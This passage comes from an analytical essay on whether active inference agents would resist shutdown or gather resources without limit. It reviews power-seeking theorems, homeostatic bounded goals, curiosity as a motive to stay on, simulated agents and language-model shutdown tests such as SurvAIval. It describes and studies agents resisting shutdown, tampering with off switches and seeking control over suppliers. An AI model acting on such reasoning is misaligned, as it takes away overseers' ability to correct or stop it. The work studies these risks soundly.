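Suppose C gives 60 percent to carrying in a box, 39 percent to sorting boxes and 1 percent to being interrupted, and the operator has interrupted half of the robot's trips outside. If the program records an interrupted trip as "tried to carry a box, got switched off", the robot expects the same to happen on half of its future trips. Going outside then has a risk of 1.86 nats and staying in has a risk of 0.94, so it stays in. If the program records the forced action as "stopped", those trips don't count against carrying boxes. Going outside has a risk of 0.51, and the robot keeps going out. (No one seems to have published a test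 of this.)

The second kind of record makes the agent resemble a Q-learning agent. It would still resemble one under sophisticated inference, because it would assume that its later actions will be the ones with the lowest G. An agent that instead predicted its later actions from its history would behave more like a Sarsa agent.

Careful bookkeeping may stop working in an agent that can add to its own model, since the agent could notice that a person with a remote control tends to appear shortly before its plans fail. Curiosity would also lead an agent to seek interruptions before it learned to avoid them. A robot with a novelty term in its expected free energy and little experience of the outdoors would go out partly to find out how often it gets switched off there.

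A robot that stays indoors to avoid interruptions gathers no new evidence about the outdoors, so it might never stop expecting them, even after the rainy season had ended. Milosevic and colleagues show that an active inference agent that learns its world model while improving its behaviour has the structure of performative reinforcement learning, in which the agent's actions change the problem it is learning to solve.

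Ignoring interruptions isn't ideal either. Orseau and Armstrong leave open the case of a robot that is switched off every night at 2 a.m. People would want it to put down whatever it was carrying before then, so it has to expect the shutdown. Orseau and Armstrong suspect that this needs a completely different solution. An active inference agent could easily learn the schedule by counting, but if C made "off" improbable, the same forecast would give it a reason to be somewhere it couldn't be switched off at that time.

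## Whether it would gather resources without limit

The argument that agents have a reason to stay on also applies to resources, because electricity, spare parts and money help with most goals too. If the warehouse robot earns a point for every parcel it moves, each extra battery lets it earn more points, so it has no reason to stop at any particular number. This is another case of instrumental convergence. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, cites Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom for the claim that a wide variety of agents would seek power for this reason.

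An active inference agent might be more restrained, since its preferences (C) can favour a moderate amount of resources. How much this limits its resource gathering depends on what else is in C and on the other parts of expected free energy (G).

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) expressed part of the argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They define an agent's power in a state as how well it could do from there on average, across many possible reward functions. They then count the reward functions that favour each choice.

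Suppose a robot has to settle permanently in one of three charging bays or in the off state, and these four states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. There are 24 possible orders, and off has the highest reward in 6 of them. In the other 18, the robot does best by staying on. The general proof uses the fact that if a reward function favours a small set of options, and a larger set contains a copy of the small one, then swapping the rewards of the small set and its copy gives a function that favours the larger set.

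Turner and colleagues proved that, given this kind of symmetry, most reward functions favour keeping options open. They also proved that agents maximizing their long-run average reward tend to avoid shutdown, because an agent that is off can't reach any other state. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour avoiding immediate death, even though most are very different from the game's actual score.

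Neither result is about gathering resources. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others if they care almost as much about the future as the present. Their theorems also assume an agent that acts optimally and always knows what state it is in. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends one of the results to nearly optimal agents. The swapping argument works just as well on the probabilities in C, as in the earlier example with a random C.

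Thorstad objects that the theorems are about avoiding shutdown, while the fear is that agents will take so much power that people permanently lose control. He also questions the theorems' reliance on counting states. Suppose designers replaced the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. By the logic of the theorems, most reward functions would favour entering Dreamland. If agents would go there, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If they wouldn't, because all those states are worth about the same to them, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

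Thorstad's other objection is that agents act on the values they have, not on rearranged versions of them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one.

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) describes an older model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which an agent moves resources between regions of the universe to get the highest total utility. The agent doesn't mind draining a region it is indifferent to, and it prefers to do so if the resources would be more useful elsewhere. Thorstad complains that theorems of this kind often assume very little about how people will design agents, and leave out any moral understanding the agents might have.

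The question is then which preferences a designer would pick, and whether they would hold the agent back.

### A preference for a moderate amount

Suppose the warehouse robot keeps a reserve of spare parts. Its C is a bell curve over the size of the reserve, with its peak at 50 units and a standard deviation of 5. If the robot can count the parts exactly and a plan is certain to leave it with x units, then

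G = (x − 50)² / (2 × 5²) + constant

The table shows how much worse each amount is than 50. These figures are an illustration, not a published result.

| Units in reserve | Extra G, in nats |
|---|---|
| 45 or 55 | 0.5 |
| 40 or 60 | 2 |
| 30 or 70 | 8 |
| 0 or 100 | 50 |

For the robot, holding 100 units is as bad as holding none. At a precision of 1, it would choose 100 over 50 less than once in a billion billion times, whereas a robot that earned a point for every unit would always choose 100.

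Biologists call this kind of regulation homeostasis. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) uses it to define reward. In this theory, an animal's drive is the distance between its internal state, such as its temperature or blood sugar, and a set point. An outcome is rewarding if it reduces the drive, so food is rewarding to a hungry animal and unpleasant to an overfed one. The paper proves that an animal that maximizes its discounted rewards also minimizes its discounted deviations from the set point. Discounting matters because without it, returning to the set point later would fully make up for any deviation, however dangerous.

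Keramati and Gutkin note that the drive can also be read as surprise, and the 50 nats in the table are a drive in this sense. So a reward maximizer can be just as restrained as an active inference agent if its reward has a peak. The restraint comes from the peak, and active inference just makes a peak easy to write down. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) treats homeostasis as keeping a stock near a set point, and solves it with reinforcement learning methods.

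Pihlakas (2024) argues in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* that AI agents should have several bounded goals of this kind, because they lower the stakes and give an agent less reason to do anything extreme. Pihlakas built small grid worlds to test whether agents can handle such goals. In one, an agent loses points for having too little or too much food or drink, and extra food doesn't make up for a lack of drink. C can work the same way. If the robot has the same preference about two kinds of parts, holding 60 of one and 40 of the other is 4 nats worse than holding 50 of each, although the total is the same.

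#### Two experiments on bounded goals

A goal with a limit doesn't guarantee that a trained system will respect the limit. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, could keep a drifting quantity near a target for 100 steps. They mostly could, but when they had to manage two independent quantities, they sometimes drove one far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept increasing its intake of one resource, usually by five units at a time, and finished 10,978 units above a target of 100.

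Under the task's rules, an excess of that size lost the model about 110,000 points in the last step alone, so this wasn't a clever way to score points. The model was also shown its penalties at every step. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have been copying their own recent actions, but don't report how often such failures happened. Both models are now far out of date.

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained reinforcement learning agents to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents also had three needs that grew over time, and got a reward for relieving them by seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Some agents had an extra action that directly reset all three needs to zero. Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without this action, but in only 2 of 80 with it.

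An agent could never get more than 0.75 points of relief per episode by cheating, because that was how much need it started with. On all 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, some way of solving the task was worth more. The best plans used the reset once or twice and still reached the goal. But the agents never learned this, and their actions stayed close to random. Subtracting 0.1 points for each reset fixed the problem in every run of the main task in which Metoyer tried it.

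The warehouse robot could cheat by setting its parts counter to 50, just as it might fake a reading of "off". This would make it useless, though it wouldn't lead it to gather parts without limit. Its designer would still want to rule this out, for instance by putting the preference on the hidden state (how many parts there really are) and making sure the robot's model includes the possibility that the counter is wrong.

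### When C has no moderate peak

The simplest way to lose the restraint is to build C from a reward, using the formula from the comparison with reward maximization, C ∝ exp(βR). Suppose the robot gets one point for every unit in a store that holds up to 100, and β is 1. Holding 100 units is then 50 nats better than holding 50, the exact reverse of the result in the table. This difference comes from the expected log preference, a term in G that is also part of the risk.

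If the store had no upper limit, the formula wouldn't give a C, because the probabilities would add up to infinity. A reward function can rise forever, but any C over unlimited amounts has to fall off eventually, so there is always some amount that the robot would consider too much. That limit isn't very reassuring, though, since the designer might put the peak at a billion units.

Coarse observation categories can also remove the limit. If the top category on the robot's counter is "100 or more", C assigns the same preference to 100 units and a million. A robot that preferred this category would have no reason to stop at 100, and might aim well above that to avoid dropping out of the category by accident.

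Making each extra unit worth less than the last doesn't solve the problem either, because it slows the gathering without ending it. If the reward is the logarithm of the amount, every doubling improves G by 0.69β nats, whether the robot goes from 50 units to 100 or from a million to two million. Pihlakas recommends diminishing returns for goals with no natural limit, such as making money, mainly to stop an agent from pursuing one and neglecting the rest.

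Finally, the peak may move. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a version of homeostasis in which the set point changes with circumstances. If the robot learned its preferences by counting what it usually has, a few good years could raise its preferred reserve from 50 units to 500, and it would then work to keep 500. A designer could prevent this by fixing the peak or capping the reserve the robot can learn to prefer.

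### Controlling the supply

A robot that wants exactly 50 units might still want a great deal of control over other people. Suppose its supplier is unreliable, so the robot expects to have 50 units on average but with a standard deviation of 10. It could make its stock steadier by taking over the supplier or by keeping rival buyers away. How much it gains depends on how narrow the peak in C is:

| Standard deviation in C | Extra G for holding 100 units instead of 50 | Risk per step from the unreliable supplier |
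|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 1,250 | 47.2 |

(The last column is the KL divergence between two bell curves with the same centre. Neither it nor the conclusion drawn from it is a published result.)

A narrow peak protects best against hoarding, but it also gives the robot the strongest reason to control the supplier. With a standard deviation of 5, taking over the supplier would save the robot up to 0.81 nats a day, or nearly 300 over a year. With a standard deviation of 10, it would save nothing, because the supplier is already as reliable as C requires.

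An agent that cared only about its average distance from the set point would always want the stock to be a little steadier. The information term makes an active inference agent stop seeking more steadiness once its forecast is as narrow as C, for the same reason that it aimed for a 99 percent chance of success instead of certainty. A designer can therefore limit this motive by making the peak broad, but that also allows somewhat more hoarding.

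The robot also affects things other than its reserve. If C is indifferent to how many parts the neighbouring warehouse has, it gives the robot no reason to avoid emptying that warehouse to keep the reserve at 50. Benson-Tilsen and Soares found the same result for regions an agent doesn't care about. Similarly, a bounded preference about spare parts doesn't limit the money the robot collects to buy them, unless C covers money too. A designer would have to include other people's property and consent in C, and the robot would need a way to observe them.

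Homeostatic agents act before a shortage occurs. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an animal that gets a signal an hour before an injection of alcohol that will lower its temperature. It learned to start warming itself at the signal, as real animals do. A robot that learned to predict late deliveries could similarly order early, which is harmless, or harm another customer by seizing their order. Either action would bring its stock back to 50.

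### Reserves against rare disasters

The robot may also want more than 50 units as insurance if running out has permanent consequences. Otherwise, if having too much is as bad for it as having too little, uncertainty about deliveries doesn't by itself give it a reason to hold extra.

Suppose that with 50 units there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of a breakdown that the robot can't repair, after which it stays off for good. With 55 units, there is no such chance. C gives "off" a probability of one in a million, and divides the rest among sizes of the reserve as before. Holding 55 units costs an extra 0.5 nats a day, which over a month is more than the safety is worth. But the chance of already being off grows every day. If the robot plans more than about 130 days ahead, it does better to hold 55. If only 60 units would prevent the breakdown, the extra cost is 2 nats a day, and the robot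 would pay it if it planned more than about 520 days ahead. (These figures come from adding up the risk for each day and are an illustration only.)

The incentive to gather resources comes from the risk term, added up over a long plan. A designer could reduce it by shortening the planning horizon or giving being off a higher probability in C. People could also offer to restock the robot quickly after a breakdown. If it trusted them to do so, it would have less to lose by running out.

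Disasters are worse for agents that become less able to look after themselves as their resources run low. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) calls this loss of ability vulnerability. A robot with a low battery can't travel far to find a charger, so a small shortage can lead to a larger one. An agent whose model included this would have a stronger reason to keep a reserve, even if its preferred amount hadn't changed.

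### Curiosity as a reason to acquire things and stay on

Even if C includes no preference for having more resources, information gain can make them valuable. Suppose the robot wants to know whether a shipment is damaged and thinks the chance is one half. Leaving aside any preferences about the readings themselves, a sensor that is right 90 percent of the time is worth 0.37 nats. A second, independent sensor of the same kind adds 0.15, and a third adds 0.08. The total can never exceed 0.69 nats, the most the robot can learn about one yes-or-no question.

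The robot has little reason to collect sensors for a single question, but it does have reason to if new questions keep arriving. If building one sensor means holding 60 units of parts for a day instead of 50, the robot incurs a penalty of 2 nats. At one new question a day, the sensor makes up for that penalty in six days. The robot's preference for a moderate reserve delays building the sensor but doesn't prevent it. The same reasoning applies to experiments, which produce observations that the robot wouldn't otherwise get.

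Computing power is a less direct case. G includes what an agent expects to learn from observations, on the assumption that the agent can work out what they mean. The agent would want a faster processor only if its model included the fact that slow thinking leads to worse beliefs or plans. Wen expects his agents to budget computation so that they learn as much as possible from each unit. Such an agent could use computation sparingly, but it could also want more if each extra unit still taught it something.

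Information gain is also a reason to stay on, since an agent that is off learns nothing. Suppose that, on preferences alone, obeying a stop order scores 1 nat better than refusing. If the agent expects to settle two more yes-or-no questions by staying on, the answers are worth 1.39 nats and it refuses. If obeying scores 4.6 nats better, the agent refuses only if it expects to settle at least seven questions. Turner and colleagues mention a similar effect in Atari games, where avoiding death helps an agent satisfy its curiosity as well as finish the game.

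The agent's curiosity about fixed facts fades as it learns them, but the information term also counts hidden states that keep changing. If the robot has a die and its model treats the upper face as a hidden state, every roll it watches gives it 1.79 nats of information, however many it has seen. An agent with weak preferences could watch dice forever and would have a reason to resist anyone who tried to stop it. This follows from the definition of information gain, though it isn't a published result about shutdown.

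Reinforcement learning agents with curiosity rewards can have a similar problem. Metoyer describes an experiment in which Burda and colleagues gave such an agent a television and a way to change the channel. The television drastically slowed learning, although the agent sometimes still learned the task.

In 2013 Laurent Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter studied a knowledge-seeking agent, an idealized agent whose only goal is to learn what kind of environment it is in. They showed that it doesn't count noise as information, so it loses interest in dice rolls, and that it avoids traps it can't escape from. A permanent shutdown would look like such a trap to an agent that still had something to learn.

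Unlike ordinary information gain, the novelty term in some versions of G fades once the agent has learned its model. A designer worried about endless curiosity could therefore keep the novelty term and leave out information about changing states. The agent would then stop looking for new sensors once it understood its surroundings, but it would also lose the reason to ask what people want today, even if their wishes had changed since yesterday. Alternatively, the designer could keep the whole information term and make the preference for obeying a stop order strong enough to outweigh anything the agent could expect to learn within its planning horizon.

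## What simulated agents have done

Researchers have run many simulations of active inference agents, but few bear on shutdown. In the most relevant one, the agent can die, but nobody tries to switch it off.

### An agent that can starve or fall

*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024) is mainly about another theory, in which an agent tries to keep its future actions and states as varied as possible. For comparison, the paper also tests an active inference agent in two simulated worlds.

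One world is a grid of four rooms with food in a corner of each. Each step uses one unit of energy, and eating restores some. If the agent's energy reaches zero, it enters an absorbing state and never moves again. In the other world, the agent pushes a cart along a track to balance a pole. It enters an absorbing state if the pole tilts more than 36 degrees or the cart reaches the end of the track. The agent always observes its exact state, so ambiguity is zero and G is just the risk. It plans 200 steps ahead, which is four seconds for the cart.

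In both worlds, the agent kept to a small, predictable set of safe states. On the grid it settled at the food, and on the track it kept the pole at small angles. The variety-seeking agent explored all four rooms and swung its pole from side to side.

The grid agent's behavior is weaker evidence of a survival drive than the cart agent's. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues gave the grid agent a slight preference for being at the food, and they explain that even a tiny preference makes it stay there. It would therefore have stayed even if it couldn't starve. The cart agent preferred all positions and angles short of failure equally, so a preference for keeping the pole upright can't explain its caution.

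#### The survival proof

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, an active inference agent makes the same choices as an agent that gets a reward of 1 for every step it is alive and 0 for every step it is dead. The proof assumes that the agent plans over an endless future but gives later steps less weight, that the world is deterministic, and that C spreads its probability evenly over the states in which the agent is alive.

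They start from a version of G with preferences over states:

G(s) = E( ln P(s′|s, a) − ln C(s′) + γ G(s′) )

Here s is the current state, a is the action, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later steps. In a deterministic world, each action leads to one known state. P is therefore 1, its logarithm is zero, and the formula becomes

G(s) = − ln C(s′) + γ G(s′)

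To minimize this, the agent must maximize the discounted sum of ln C over the states it passes through, so ln C works as a reward. If C gives every living state the same probability and every absorbing state a much lower one, this reward has only two values. Rescaling them to 1 and 0 doesn't change which plan is best, because every plan goes on forever and the sum still includes the absorbing state after the agent dies.

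Da Costa and colleagues needed infinitely sharp preferences for their equivalence result, because entropy could otherwise change the agent's choice. In a deterministic world, the agent has no entropy to gain. Determinism also removes the small tolerance for shutdown that target matching produced, because every plan either avoids shutdown or leads to it, and none offers a 1 percent chance of being off.

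The simulations only approximated the proof's conditions, because the agent planned 200 steps ahead rather than infinitely far. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found that the further ahead the cart agent planned, the more it behaved like the reward maximizer.

#### Where the survival drive comes from

The agent avoids death because its designers gave the absorbing states, in which it is dead, a far lower probability in C than the others. They kept that probability above zero so that its logarithm stayed finite. If C instead gave the absorbing state a higher probability than each living state, the same proof would show that the agent maximizes the time it spends dead.

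A designer could make that mistake easily, since C has to divide its probability among all the living states. Suppose a robot has 1,000 working states and one off state, its world is deterministic, and C treats all the working states alike. (The figures follow from the formula and are not a published result.)

| Probability that C gives to "off" | Penalty per step while off | Penalty per step while working | The robot prefers |
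|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 6.9 | Working |
| 1 in 1,001 | 6.9 | 6.9 | Neither |
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 6.9 | Being off |

In the Allow and Block example, a probability of 1 percent for "off" made the robot block its switch almost every time, but here the same probability makes it head for the switch. The behavior differs because C in the earlier example gave the other 99 percent to a single observation, "working", while here each working state gets less than a tenth of a percent. The robot also gets no credit for moving among the working states, because it knows in advance where it will be. Someone who read only the figure for "off" could therefore predict the wrong behavior.

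The simulations also don't include anyone who wants the agent to stop. Starving and falling are accidents that an operator would want it to avoid, and the agent's preferences, C, include nothing about obeying people. A robot that reliably recharges itself might or might not resist being switched off, and we can't tell which from these two simulated worlds.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues simulated a cat that chases a mouse and kills it by catching it. A mouse rewarded for staying alive learned to lead the cat around an obstacle and then reach the unguarded food. About 90 percent of its circuits were clockwise, while the variety-seeking mouse circled in both directions about equally often. They didn't report results for an active inference mouse, and their proof doesn't cover one in this simulation because the cat moves partly at random.

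#### Survival without a preference for it

The variety-seeking agent also avoids death, although it has no preference distribution (C). An absorbing state allows only one action forever, so an agent that wants varied actions has nothing to gain there. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues write that their theory "implicitly incorporates a survival instinct". This counts against the idea that Kiefer's tendency towards variety would make an agent easier to switch off. At least in this form, the tendency gives the agent a reason to stay on that a designer can't remove by editing its preferences.

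Another simulated agent aimed only to keep its choices close to random picks from the available actions. Its score, like risk, was a KL divergence, but it compared actions instead of outcomes. An absorbing state offers only one action, so the agent matched its target there as well as anywhere else. It had no reason to avoid starving, and it died quickly on the grid. So an agent can minimize a divergence without any drive to survive.

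### An agent that walks into a trap

The two arms of the maze that Wilson and colleagues studied are also absorbing states, but their agent enters one by choice.

Empowerment is the largest amount of information that the agent's choice of action could carry about its next observation. It starts at 1 bit because going left and going right offer the same even chance of cheese, so the agent's three actions amount to two options. After the agent sees the cue, left and right become separate options, which raises empowerment to log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. The agent then goes to the cheese, where its empowerment falls to zero.

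The maze agent gains options and then gives them all up for an outcome it prefers. This fits the calculations about C better than the idea that active inference agents always try to keep their options open. The cart avoids its absorbing state because C assigns that state a low probability, while the maze agent enters one because C assigns cheese a high probability. If C strongly favoured being off after a stop order, a similar agent might first check whether the order was real and then shut down for good.

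The maze is a very small demonstration. Wilson and colleagues set the agent's beliefs about the maze by hand and made them correct. They also measured empowerment over all the actions the agent could take, not just those it would choose given its preferences. They compare this to a footballer in front of an open goal, who could send the ball anywhere but will in practice shoot. If they had counted only the actions the agent would choose, an agent that likes cheese would have had zero empowerment throughout, because it always goes to the cue and then to the cheese.

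#### What they conclude about control

Wilson and colleagues sort agents into three categories, those with no empowerment, some empowerment and maximum empowerment. Based on these categories, they argue that control must shift from outside constraints to preferences. For agents with maximum empowerment, they also recommend social and normative input.

This view implies that an off switch, as an outside control, should matter less for more capable agents. The maze gives little support for that. The same agent passes through all three categories in two moves, so the right way to govern it would have to change twice within a few seconds. A programmer could also halt the simulation as easily at 1.585 bits as at zero.

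Empowerment over whether the robot is off would be a more useful measure for shutdown. In the Allow and Block example, choosing Block instead of Allow lowers the robot's chance of being off from 90 percent to 10 percent, which gives it about 0.53 bits of this empowerment. If blocking had no effect, the robot would have none, however much control it had over parcels. This calculation is an illustration, not a published result. Wilson and colleagues similarly propose measuring empowerment only over the kinds of observation that the agent has preferences about.

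### Hard goals, soft goals and unfamiliar plans

*Prior preferences in active inference agents* compares agents that differ only in C. Each agent starts in the top left corner of a three-by-three grid and has to reach the bottom right corner in four moves. Six of the 256 possible plans succeed. The agents don't know at first what their moves do, so they have to learn B as they go.

The researchers gave some agents a hard goal, with nearly all of C on one square, and others a soft goal, with more probability on squares closer to the corner. Some agents of each type also had a different C for each step, which gave them a series of intermediate goals, a method the researchers call goal shaping. They trained ten agents of each of the four kinds for 200 episodes.

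With shaping and hard goals, all ten agents succeeded in every episode from the eighth onwards. With shaping and soft goals, they took longer to learn and still failed occasionally after that. Agents without shaping did worse. Their success rate dropped sharply around episode 50 and then recovered, and at least 60 percent of them reached the corner in most later episodes. Without shaping, soft goals did slightly better than hard ones, with agents at the goal 15 percent of the time compared with 14.2 percent. If these figures count time steps, the maximum possible was 20 percent, because an agent could reach the goal only on the last of five steps.

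The agents with shaping learned less about the grid because they settled on one route. Those without it found all six, and the researchers suggest that this might help them if a route were blocked, though they didn't test it. The same knowledge could also help a robot get around a person who steps in front of it to shut it down.

#### Why ignorance can look safe

The agents without shaping came to rate some failing plans above successful ones, mainly because the failing plans had low risk. The agents had rarely tried those plans, so they didn't know where the plans led. A vague forecast spreads probability over many squares, including the goal, so it diverges less from C than a confident forecast of being in the wrong place.

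The following figures, which aren't from the experiment, show how this can happen. Suppose C assigns a probability of 92 percent to the goal and 1 percent to each of the other eight squares. A plan that is certain to reach the goal on the fourth move spends the first three moves in 1 percent squares. Its risk is 4.6 nats for each of those moves and 0.1 for the last, or 13.9 in total. A plan the agent knows nothing about, with a forecast spread evenly over all nine squares, has a risk of 1.9 nats per move, or 7.6 in total. The agent therefore prefers the unknown plan to one it knows will work. Intermediate goals solve this by making each square along the route the preferred one when the agent gets there.

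The same effect could lead a robot to tamper with an off switch it doesn't understand. Suppose C gives "off" 1 percent and "working" 99 percent, and the robot is sure that it will be off if it leaves the switch alone. That plan has a risk of 4.6 nats. If the robot has never touched the switch's wiring and thinks that doing so is equally likely to leave it on or off, touching the wiring has a risk of 1.6. It doesn't need to know how to disable the switch to have a reason to try. If nobody were about to switch it off, the wiring would still have a risk of 1.6 but carrying on would have a risk of only 0.01, so it would leave the wiring alone. (This is also an illustration, not a published result.)

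The researchers found that soft goals reduce the problem. They also note that a plan's total score includes how well the plan explains what the agent has already observed. This counts against unfamiliar plans, though not always by enough.

These agents often reached the goal even when the plan they rated highest would have failed. They used the standard scheme, which chooses each move by the combined probability of all the plans that begin with it. Every successful plan consists of two moves right and two moves down, so the agents usually chose those moves. Someone who watched only the moves would not have known that the agents had rated a failing plan highest. Similarly, a robot could leave its off switch alone in a test while rating a plan to disable the switch above every other plan.

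### The missing test

No one seems to have published a test in which an active inference agent faces an off switch or a person who interrupts it. The interruption test in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) would be simple to adapt, but the published results are for reinforcement learning agents.

*Human-Robot Kinaesthetic Interaction Based on Free Energy Principle* (Sawada, Ohata and Tani, 2023) reports the closest experiment with a real person. The researchers trained a robot on several patterns of movement, and while it was performing one, an experimenter tried to push it into another. A neural network based on the free energy principle controlled the robot. The network's meta-prior, a parameter that regulates the complexity term in free energy, affects how strongly the robot's expectations shape its response to what it senses.

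The experimenter needed more force to redirect the robot when the meta-prior was high than when it was low. Because Sawada and colleagues changed the meta-prior during the interaction, a designer could presumably make such a robot easier to redirect without retraining it. The experimenter also had to push harder to make the robot switch between movements in a way it hadn't practised. If this carries over to stopping, a robot that has never practised being stopped might be harder to stop by hand. An earlier study from the same line of research, *Cognitive and motor compliance in intentional human-robot interaction* (2019), examined harmonious and conflicting movement between people and a human-sized robot called Torobo.

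The force with which these robots resist a push measures how firmly they keep to the movement they expect. It doesn't show that they foresee a push and plan to avoid it. How hard a robot is to push therefore doesn't show whether it would hide its off switch.

Simulated hazards are another partial substitute for a shutdown test. Sajid and colleagues gave an agent on a frozen lake a strong dislike of holes, but falling into a hole is different from being stopped by a person who has a reason to do so. They also ran an agent that had no preferences and couldn't learn any, and it still reached the Frisbee 44 percent of the time because it explored. An experiment with an off switch would therefore need to compare the agent with a version that had no preference about being off, since exploration alone might explain why an agent pressed or avoided the switch.

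#### What a direct test could measure

Leike and colleagues designed a corridor test in which the agent can press a button to disable the interruption. Running the test with an active inference agent could show whether target matching affects how the agent responds to shutdown in practice.

Suppose pressing the button costs nothing, C gives 90 percent to finishing the trip and 10 percent to being interrupted, and the agent can see which one happens. A reward maximizer that prefers finishing would press the button whenever there was any chance of an interruption. The active inference agent would press it only when that chance was above about 26 percent. Below that, leaving the button alone brings the forecast closer to C than a certain success would. The original 50 percent chance wouldn't distinguish the two agents, because both would press the button, so the experimenter would have to try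 lower chances as well. (These predictions follow from the definition of G, and nobody seems to have tested them.)

The experimenter would also have to control what the agent knows. Leike and colleagues warn that their safety measure can fail if an agent knows beforehand whether it will be interrupted. An active inference agent might learn this from the pattern of interruptions and could then look safe by leaving the button alone when no interruption was coming.

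### Tests on language models

Shutdown tests on language models are much more common. In the maths test by Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad reviews, telling Grok 4 that allowing shutdown took priority over every other instruction cut its resistance to 2 percent. In the DeepMind follow-up, resistance also vanished when the researchers told the models they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. *SurvAIval*, from November 2026, tested 15 models in 142 scenarios in which a simulated person leaves the model to make a decision about itself, such as whether to accept shutdown or give up access to a system. The models acted to protect themselves in 26.4 percent of 6,944 conversations, with rates from 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70 percent of those cases, the person didn't get the outcome they needed. The models blocked the outcome the person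 needed in 24 percent of conversations when they faced permanent deletion, and in 12 percent when they faced restriction instead.

These results don't show what an active inference agent would do, because the language models don't choose actions by calculating expected free energy (G) and have no preferences (C) that an experimenter can read or set. When a new prompt changes a model's behaviour, it may have changed the model's goals, its interpretation of the instructions, or its predictions. In a hand-built active inference agent, an experimenter could change C without changing how the agent interprets observations (A) or predicts the effects of its actions (B). Fitting a C to each language model afterwards wouldn't help, because a C can be found to fit any behaviour.

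*SurvAIval* compared pairs of scenarios that differed in only one respect. A coding agent that had to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10 percent of conversations, but in 54 percent when its memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Da Costa and colleagues sketch a robot that learns to protect itself so that it can protect people. Their sketch predicts a difference of this kind, and a similar pair of simulations could test that prediction.

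The results are most relevant to the agents that Wen proposes, in which a language model compares the plans. Whatever makes some language models resist shutdown could affect that comparison, even if the preferences written in C would otherwise lead the agent to accept being shut down.
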